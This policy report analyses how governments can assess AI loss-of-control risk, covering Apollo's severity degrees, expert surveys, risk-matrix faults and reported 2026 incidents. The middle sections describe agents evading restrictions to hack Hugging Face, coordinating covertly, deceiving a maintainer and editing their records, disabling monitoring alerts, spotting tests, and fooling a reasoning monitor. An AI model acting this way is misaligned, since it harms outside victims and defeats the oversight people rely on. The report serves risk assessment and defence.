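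Some of the disagreement about evidence comes from differing definitions of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice. The code's definition requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so it arguably covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition would exclude this case because it requires "no clear path to regaining control", and here regaining control was simple.

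Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

| Degree | Meaning | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Under about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain | Over about $1.4 billion |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | Around $550 trillion |

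The lower threshold comes from a 2011 US assessment of national risks, which treated a cyber attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The $1 billion threshold was the highest in the US assessment, which used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure. An agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore count only as a deviation, although a flood that did the same damage would have been a national event under the US assessment. A small country would need an even lower threshold.

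To compare scenarios, Stix and colleagues convert each loss into a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A $1.4 billion loss scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. A $10 million loss would score 47, which looks close to the threshold even though the loss is 140 times smaller.

The scores are meant to capture severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for both, so an agent that caused little economic harm but evaded removal for a year would score low on persistence. A national assessor should record persistence separately, in days or months, because an agent that is hard to remove may be the best early sign of a worse incident.

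Stix and colleagues also found few detailed accounts of how control might be lost. They identified 40 relevant scenarios in 130 works but could estimate the cost of only 12. The least expensive of the 12 would cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, and four end in human extinction. Writers had concentrated on disasters far larger than anything observed, which helps explain why critics considered the subject speculative.

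### The evidence before the summer of 2026

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not predicting a Hollywood film. The speech showed that security officials took the possibility seriously, but it adds little to the evidence because McCallum described no incidents.

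The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI ran these tests in simplified, controlled settings and thought a real attempt would probably fail. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

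That was evidence of growing ability, but there was much less evidence that models tend to use it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to do some of the work.

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time. It covered only situations with no clear way to regain control, so it did not rule out an agent that broke into another company's computers and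 was then stopped.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The most serious case emerged in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. The agents gained internet access and a way to contact one another, though they were supposed to have neither. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face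 incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board had already come back once after being wiped.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. OpenAI limited the inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to the week of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders therefore know much less about the earlier weeks, which matter most for judging how long agents can operate unnoticed.

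Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration error. The instructions for security exercises built by an outside company wrongly stated that Claude models had no internet access. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly identified a real company as a fictional target with a similar name, copied its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

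AISI then ran its own test in late July, giving seven models a security exercise in a total of 122 runs. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by exceeding the limits of the task. AISI did not specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

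UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

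Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's tests, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first search of its own records covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found incidents in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure would be a sensible national estimate, because many of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no way to leave the test environment, and AISI's runs were not independent of one another, since later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones left behind.

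### Where the incidents fall on Apollo's scale

All these incidents look like deviations. Nothing the developers or AISI have disclosed suggests losses near $1.4 billion, and people regained control each time. The cases differ much more in how the agents behaved:

| Case | How agents reached outsiders | Signs of active loss of control | Main known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They got round restrictions | Coordination, and attempts to keep plans secret | A break-in, and exposure of some OpenAI data |
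| Anthropic's four incidents | A configuration error left access open | Harmful actions despite evidence that targets were real, but no concealment or coordination | Outside systems breached and records deleted |
| AISI's test | Testers allowed internet access | Deception of a real person, and editing of earlier activity | A failed attack, with no harm found |

The Hugging Face case comes closest to bounded loss of control because it lasted so long. It also had a passive element. ITPro reports that OpenAI admits early signs of misbehaviour could have prompted an earlier response, so the agents persisted partly because of weak supervision, as well as their own ability.

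These cases show that some agents will break rules, deceive people and keep going for hours or days to finish a task. Most catastrophic scenarios require an agent to do more than these did. The cases do not show that an agent can survive a determined attempt to remove it, or that it would pursue a goal nobody had given it. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, and in some cases the models tried to stop.

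Severity also depends on what an agent can access. Stix and colleagues advise governments to look at where an organisation uses an agent, what tools the agent has and what it has permission to do, since these are easier to control than the model's tendencies. An agent that deletes records at a small company causes a deviation, but the same agent doing so in a national payment system could cause bounded loss of control. Officials can therefore study some of the more severe cases now by examining which agents already have access to essential services.

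### Lower rates in Anthropic's newer models

AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run in a simulation and added facts to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked the model about the attack, it usually answered that a real person would be harmed.

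This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model didn't know its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

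| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate fell sharply in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, but rose with each OpenAI model. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because, when GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same priorities might overcome. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

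Anthropic's own tests also found an improvement, though sometimes a smaller one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In a simulation based on one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

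Part of the fall may reflect newer models recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of samples, while the later Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall reflects better behaviour. The OpenAI results are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought the targets were real. OpenAI says its own tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

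### Two readings of the incidents

Sceptics can argue that testers created most of these problems by asking agents to hack, giving them very hard tasks, removing the usual filters and leaving an internet connection open. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* takes roughly this view, arguing that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves but are easy to set up for an attack. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports another case, in which a similar configuration error led GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic believes that isolating its tests properly would have prevented all four of its incidents, and that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied closely. On this reading, the remedy is better test security,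 and the incidents are weak evidence of how an accounting agent would behave in an ordinary office.

OpenAI describes its own incident as a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro. The behaviour looks like an early, mild form of what theorists feared. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone; they did so because it helped with the task. Ordinary businesses also give agents difficult tasks, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that they increasingly let models work for long periods without supervision. Capabilities have also grown since the International AI Safety Report's judgement in February. OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets its "critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level at which the company requires safeguards against both criminals and the model itself.

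The sceptical reading fits Anthropic's and AISI's cases better than OpenAI's. Testers left internet access open in the first two, but OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to stop them. How an agent got out also doesn't explain why it then attacked strangers. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its view after a fuller investigation.

Deviations therefore no longer belong under speculative risks, even for a government that assesses only documented harms. There is evidence for several components of bounded loss of control, but no complete case. Strict loss of control remains theoretical. Putting all three degrees in a single entry would let sceptics dismiss the documented harms, or let campaigners cite an incident such as a deleted database as proof that extinction is coming.

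### RAND's proposals for an emergency

In July 2025, a year before these incidents, the policy research institute RAND Europe proposed emergency preparations for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system. Its proposals cover detection, escalation and containment.

For detection, RAND wants governments and developers to agree on warning signs and how to test for them, so that they share a definition of a dangerous result. The 2026 incidents showed the need for this. AISI had no monitor designed to watch its test as it ran, and discovered the problem through general security monitoring of unusual data transfers. AI monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated. METR's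 chief scientist described the AI tools METR used to analyse the Hugging Face attack as very credulous. A monitor should therefore check what an agent did as well as the reasons it gave.

Escalation means deciding beforehand who must tell whom about an incident, and how serious it must be before they do. RAND recommends clear procedures linking developers with governments, joint exercises, and protected channels for employees to report dangers. For example, if an AI agent left a laboratory and entered a hospital's network, the laboratory might know first, but the hospital would have to decide which machines it could safely disconnect. They would lose time if they didn't already know how to contact each other.

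RAND recommends preparing containment plans and technical measures before an incident, including ways to shut a system down or cut it off from networks. AISI could end all its runs and isolate the machines within an hour because it controlled the computers. An agent running on rented servers in several countries would be much harder to stop, and no government could recall every copy of a model that anyone can download. RAND's proposals are modest and would also help against human hackers. The UK began planning for agent incidents only in October 2026.

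### What should change a government's rating

Officials should decide in advance which observations would change their rating, because it is easy to explain an incident away afterwards. Intelligence agencies call this "indications and warning", and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI. The methods are still developing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

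A government should raise its likelihood rating if agents attack outsiders or weaken supervision during ordinary work with normal safeguards on. In August, AISI saw no clear indication of similar attacks outside testing. But in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI listed no outside victims and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. These incidents already justify a somewhat higher likelihood rating for mild incidents, because coding is one of the most common uses of agents.

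The severity rating should rise if an agent keeps running after a competent attempt to remove it, copies itself to computers its owner doesn't control, or gains control of an essential service. Any of these would be a step from deviation towards bounded loss of control, even if the first incident did very little damage.

Low rates of misconduct in tests should reduce the rating only if the models didn't suspect they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1 per cent, but voices suspicion in 900 of them and never attacks in those. Its rate in the other 100 runs is 10 per cent, which is the more relevant figure for real use. To justify a lower rating, independent testers would need to find low rates among unsuspecting models from several developers, on hard tasks with real opportunities to misbehave.

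A fall in reported incidents would also be good evidence, provided that developers have to report them. The US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the OpenAI case was unprecedented, because reporting is still voluntary. Officials should track both the number of incidents and how much agents are used. If incidents doubled while use grew fivefold, the rate of incidents relative to use would fall by 60 per cent, but the country would still have twice as many to deal with.

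Officials could lower their estimate of residual risk if exercises showed that developers, hospitals and network operators could find and stop an escaped agent within hours. They should not change their estimate of inherent risk, and they should repeat the exercises whenever a much more capable model appears.

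## Whether both kinds of harm can be scored on one scale

Governments pay for work on deepfake fraud and on loss of control from the same budget, so ministers will want to know which is worse. Officials can easily score both on one scale, but the ranking is much harder to trust because it depends mainly on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are, and they have almost no data on either. The UK accepts this difficulty and scores very different emergencies on one matrix, while Taiwan avoids it by leaving probability off its form. In 2025, two groups of researchers asked experts to put numbers on a range of AI harms.

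### The UK method applied to Australia

Australia has no national risk assessment. Good Ancestors, a charity that wants an Australian AI Act, used the UK's method and asked 64 experts about five threats. It reported the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

Two of the threats concern AI agents. An unreliable agent tries to do what its user wants but makes mistakes or invents results, while an unauthorised one pursues other goals or exceeds its authority. "Open-weight misuse" means people download a model and remove its safeguards. "Access to dangerous capabilities" means a model helps people carry out cyber attacks or build weapons. Loss of control means a model escapes its developer, for instance by copying itself.

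The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred. "Significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | Rated moderate harm at least 55% likely | Expected significant harm or worse | Expected catastrophic harm |
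|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% of experts | 48% | – |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that a panel of experts ranked AI risks in a different order for likelihood, severity and priority. The experts put the likelihood of harm from loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, with a median severity rating of "catastrophic". They put the likelihood of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50 per cent, with a severity of 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion. They named access to dangerous capabilities their top priority, although they considered unreliable agents more likely to cause harm and loss of control more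 severe.

The Strategist compares loss of control to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. On the UK's bands, both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. But the 10 to 20 per cent estimate for loss of control is the chance of an incident that kills nine people or costs A$20 million, while the severity score describes one that kills more than 1,000. The UK scores likelihood and impact for the same scenario. If only one in ten harmful incidents were catastrophic, a 15 per cent chance of moderate harm would mean a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which scores 3. The comparison holds only if the experts thought a typical loss of control would be catastrophic. If they were picturing the worst plausible case, the comparison overstates the likelihood of catastrophe.

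It is also unclear whether the severity figures describe one event or a year of harm. The severity key doesn't specify a period, but The Strategist gives the damage from dangerous capabilities as an annual figure. Over five years, an annual figure would mean five times as much harm as the same figure for one event.

The 64 experts came from leading universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The release doesn't explain how Good Ancestors chose them, so readers can't tell from it how well they represent Australian experts in general. None of the five threats was deepfake fraud or an influence operation, so the results are of limited use for comparing present and future harms.

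### A wider panel and a higher threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered both kinds of harm. It used the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Taiwan's list resembles. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

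Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy.

If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel's average chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards it was still above 5 per cent for all 24. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

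| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

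False information here means errors that AI systems spread by accident; deliberate disinformation was a separate risk. Loss of control had no entry of its own. The closest entry was AI misalignment, at about 17 per cent without new safeguards and 9 per cent with them.

The average severities are almost identical, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities were far more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who saw only the single score would miss that difference.

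The financial threshold creates another problem for comparing frequent harms with rare ones. At the level Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, five years of internet crime would cost more than $100 billion, enough to count as "catastrophic" without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. At least one participant reasoned from yearly totals, adding up the cost of AI discrimination in recruitment, insurance and loans. Millions of small losses and one devastating attack can therefore fall into the same category, though a government would prepare for them differently.

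### Why the two sets of numbers can't be merged

It is tempting to combine the results. The Australian panel gave dangerous capabilities a 40 to 50 per cent chance of causing moderate harm, and the international panel gave them a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An official might conclude that nearly half of all harmful incidents would be catastrophic. That would be a mistake, because the panels answered different questions:

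| | Australian study | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 64 | 272, with 34–163 per risk |
| Place | Australia | No single country |
| Harm whose likelihood they judged | About 9 deaths or A$20 million | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable social damage |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | Over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion | Same as the row above |
| Meaning of "dangerous capabilities" | AI helps people to do harm | Misuse, accidents and misaligned systems |
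| Summary of the answers | Mostly medians | Averages |

Adjusting for population size doesn't solve the problem, because no single conversion factor works for both deaths and money. A thousand deaths among about 28 million Australians is about 36 per million people, and a million deaths worldwide is about 120 per million, so the international threshold for deaths is roughly three times as high per person. For money, the national threshold is relatively higher, because A$20 billion is a much larger share of Australia's economy than $100 billion is of the world's.

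Averages and medians can also differ greatly. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the tenth puts it at 90 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, but the average is nearly 11 per cent. So even when a panel's average is 10 per cent, most of its members may think the risk is far lower. Saeri and colleagues report that their participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic outcomes.

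The second study also does not independently confirm the first. Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian study, co-wrote the Delphi paper, and Alexander Saeri contributed to the Australian study. It is normal for specialists in a small field to work together, but a government that wants a second opinion should ask a different group.

### From five years to one

Budgets are annual, so officials need to convert a five-year probability into a yearly one. They can't just divide by five, because that ignores the possibility that the event happens more than once. If the chance is the same every year, the formula is

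yearly chance = 1 − (1 − five-year chance)^(1/5)

The Australian estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for loss of control becomes about 2.1 to 4.4 per cent a year. The estimate of 40 to 50 per cent for dangerous capabilities becomes 9.7 to 12.9 per cent a year.

It is doubtful that the yearly chance stays constant for a technology that is improving quickly. A constant chance of 3.2 per cent a year adds up to 15 per cent over five years, but so does a chance that starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every year, passing 8 per cent by the fifth. If the chance rose this way, a government that planned for a constant 3.2 per cent would overspend at first and be badly underprepared by the fifth year. Experts should therefore give a separate estimate for each year.

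### How the worst case decides the ranking

The expected yearly loss from a harm is the chance of it happening in a given year multiplied by its average cost. This puts frequent and rare harms in the same unit. The figures in the following comparison are invented, except for the 3.2 per cent. That is the yearly equivalent of 15 per cent, the middle of the Australian range.

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country A$200 million every year. Suppose also that there is a 3.2 per cent chance each year of a harmful loss-of-control incident. Nine per cent of such incidents cost A$5 billion, a small share are extreme and cost A$1 trillion, and all the others cost A$100 million. The table shows what happens as the extreme share changes:

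| Share of incidents that are extreme | Average cost of an incident | Expected yearly loss | Compared with fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A$1.5 billion | A$49 million | About a quarter |
| 1% | A$10.5 billion | A$337 million | Nearly twice |
| 5% | A$50.5 billion | A$1.6 billion | About eight times |

The ranking depends almost entirely on the number that officials know least about. Fraud ranks first in the top row and second in the others, although the figures for fraud are the same in every row. In the middle row, extreme cases make up 95 per cent of the expected loss from loss of control.

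More records won't soon establish what share of harmful incidents are extreme. At 3.2 per cent a year, the country would have one harmful incident about every 31 years, and officials would need hundreds of incidents to tell whether the share is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. For fraud, the police receive enough new cases each month to improve the estimate.

An expected loss can also mislead readers about what a risk is like. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), one of the Delphi researchers, compares the risk Australians face from AI to boarding a plane when five Dreamliners crash every day. At 300 people a plane, that would be about 550,000 deaths a year. AI is plainly not killing people at that rate, so the comparison makes sense only as an average over rare disasters. It vividly conveys experts' worry, but readers could easily mistake a small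 chance of an enormous disaster for a steady stream of deaths.

To decide where to spend, ministers need to know how much the money would reduce each risk, as well as having a reliable ranking. Suppose that, in the middle row, A$10 million of bank safeguards would cut fraud losses by 20 per cent, saving A$40 million a year, while the same money spent on containing AI agents would cut the expected loss from loss of control by 5 per cent, saving about A$17 million. The money should go to fraud first, even though loss of control is the larger risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked how bad each risk was, not how easily anyone could reduce it.

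### Faults in risk matrices

Officials can use a matrix like the UK's without these calculations or precise estimates. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can also give very different risks the same rating, a fault called range compression, and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

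The UK's bands can make a risk with a smaller expected loss look worse than one with a larger expected loss. A fraud with a 26 per cent chance of costing £100 million and an attack with a 24 per cent chance of costing £900 million would both score 3 for economic impact, because each would cost hundreds of millions. The fraud would score 5 for likelihood and the attack 4, so the fraud would look worse. Yet the fraud's expected loss is £26 million, compared with £216 million for the attack.

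Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe, and that they can then be less accurate than random guessing. Suppose a matrix counts a chance above 50 per cent as high and a loss above £50 million as high. It rates a risk "medium" if one measure is high and "low" if neither is. Harm A has a 60 per cent chance of costing £15 million, so it is medium, with an expected loss of £9 million. Harm B has a 40 per cent chance of costing £35 million, so it is low, with an expected loss of £14 million. The matrix ranks the two harms in the wrong order, whereas a random guess would be right half the time.

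More likely AI harms tend to be less severe. In the Australian study, the experts thought unreliable agents were most likely to cause harm but rated their effects fairly low. They thought loss of control was least likely but most often catastrophic.

Averaging the scores can also hide large differences in the number of deaths. On the Delphi scale, level 3 covers up to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million, and level 5 anything above that. A harm sure to be level 4 averages 4, and so does an even chance of level 3 or level 5. But the level 4 harm might kill 10,000 people, while the gamble might kill 50 people or ten million. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 such faults and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

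That is good advice for fraud, where banks can supply the numbers. For loss of control, a fully quantitative method would still need a figure for the extreme share from the earlier example, and a precise-looking guess might mislead ministers more than a broad band would. The method's practical value is that officials would have to write the guess down, so others could see how much depends on it.

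### Who answers, and how much they disagree

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe depend heavily on which experts are asked. The Delphi researchers and people they recruited invited 826 specialists by name, of whom 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

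Another panel allows a rough check. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-driven event that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent by 2050. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance by 2031, apparently on the assumption that such an event does happen by 2050. If so, their overall chance for 2031 is about 16 per cent:

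0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

That figure covers AI events of every kind, yet it is lower than the Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the Delphi panel could also count slow financial losses and damage to democracy. But the gap is large enough that a government shouldn't adopt the Delphi figures without asking a second panel the same question.

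The probabilities drop steeply for worse disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave AI a 0.08 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1 per cent if it is rapid. In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, according to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Averaging such estimates gives a figure that hardly anyone on the panel believes.

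### Overlapping risks

Adding up scores works only if the risks are separate, but many AI risks overlap. If a criminal downloads an AI model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the attack could count as both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities in the Australian study. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could fall under two of their 24 risks. An official who added up the expected losses would count the same deaths twice.

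Overlap also makes it impossible to work out the overall chance of a catastrophe from separate estimates. Suppose each of 18 risks has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If all 18 risks would happen together or not at all, the chance is only 10 per cent. The Delphi panel didn't estimate how the risks are related, and the researchers warn against reading their results as showing a high overall chance of disaster.

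### Alternatives to a single score

Officials can publish a range instead of a single figure, as the UK does for a widespread IT outage. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Georgetown research centre CSET, proposes two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. If you know that one side of a six-sided die shows a star and two don't, but you can't see the other three, Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, the share the evidence supports. Plausibility is 4/6, the share the evidence doesn't rule out. The gap between them measures ignorance and shrinks as you see more sides.

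To take an invented example, an assessor of loss of control might assign 1 per cent of their belief to a catastrophe within five years and 79 per cent to no catastrophe, leaving 20 per cent undecided. The probability of catastrophe would then range from 1 to 21 per cent. Reporting only the midpoint, 11 per cent, would hide the most useful fact, that more research could greatly change the estimate.

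Ranges correct false precision, but they often overlap, so officials may be unable to say which risk is larger. They can still work out which assumptions would change the ranking. In the earlier example, loss of control ranks above fraud once more than about 0.6 per cent of incidents (one in 175) are extreme. Ministers then need to decide only whether the share is likely to be above or below that point, which is easier for experts to debate than the exact figure.

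**Scenario stress tests.** Probability estimates also leave out any outcome that nobody thought to list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is a central difficulty with the most advanced AI. It proposes that analysts imagine plausible catastrophes in a structured way, that others estimate the probability and losses of each, and that both steps be repeated. Both estimates describe the same event, which avoids the mismatch in the Australian study.

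A scenario can also show how risks interact, which separate scores miss. Suppose an escaped AI agent disrupts card payments while fraudsters circulate forged videos of officials telling people to withdraw their savings. A government could test whether banks would have enough cash and whether people would believe a correction. The main weakness of scenarios is that detail makes them seem more likely than they are. If a scenario needs three independent conditions and each has an even chance, the chance of all three occurring is one in eight.

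**Capability triggers.** A government can decide in advance what to do when tests show that AI has acquired a dangerous ability. Good Ancestors cites Google's version of this approach. In August 2025 the company reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set at the level where a model could significantly help people with few resources.

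With a trigger, assessors don't have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and the response changes as soon as the technology does. Triggers suit loss of control better than deepfakes, because cheap tools can already clone a voice and the harm now depends mostly on how people use them. A rise in losses would be a better trigger for fraud. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. A trigger for loss of control should therefore come well before the dangerous ability, and testers have to allow for models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

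Officials could rank the two kinds of harm separately, frequent ones by yearly loss and rare ones by the damage in a plausible worst case. This avoids comparing frequent harms with rare ones, which is the comparison that risk matrices handle worst. Ministers would still have to divide the money between the two lists, but they would do so openly instead of basing the split on an uncertain estimate.

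Governments could also compare each risk with the level they are prepared to tolerate, which would let a minister act on an intolerable risk of catastrophe without deciding whether it is worse than fraud. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent of surveyed national security practitioners put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, including American guidelines for dams.

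| Method | Fault it corrects | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | False precision and hidden disagreement | Overlapping ranges may give no order |
| Scenario stress tests | Unlisted outcomes, links between risks, mismatched likelihood and severity | Vivid stories seem too likely |
| Capability triggers | Guessed probabilities and outdated scores | Tests may miss an ability |
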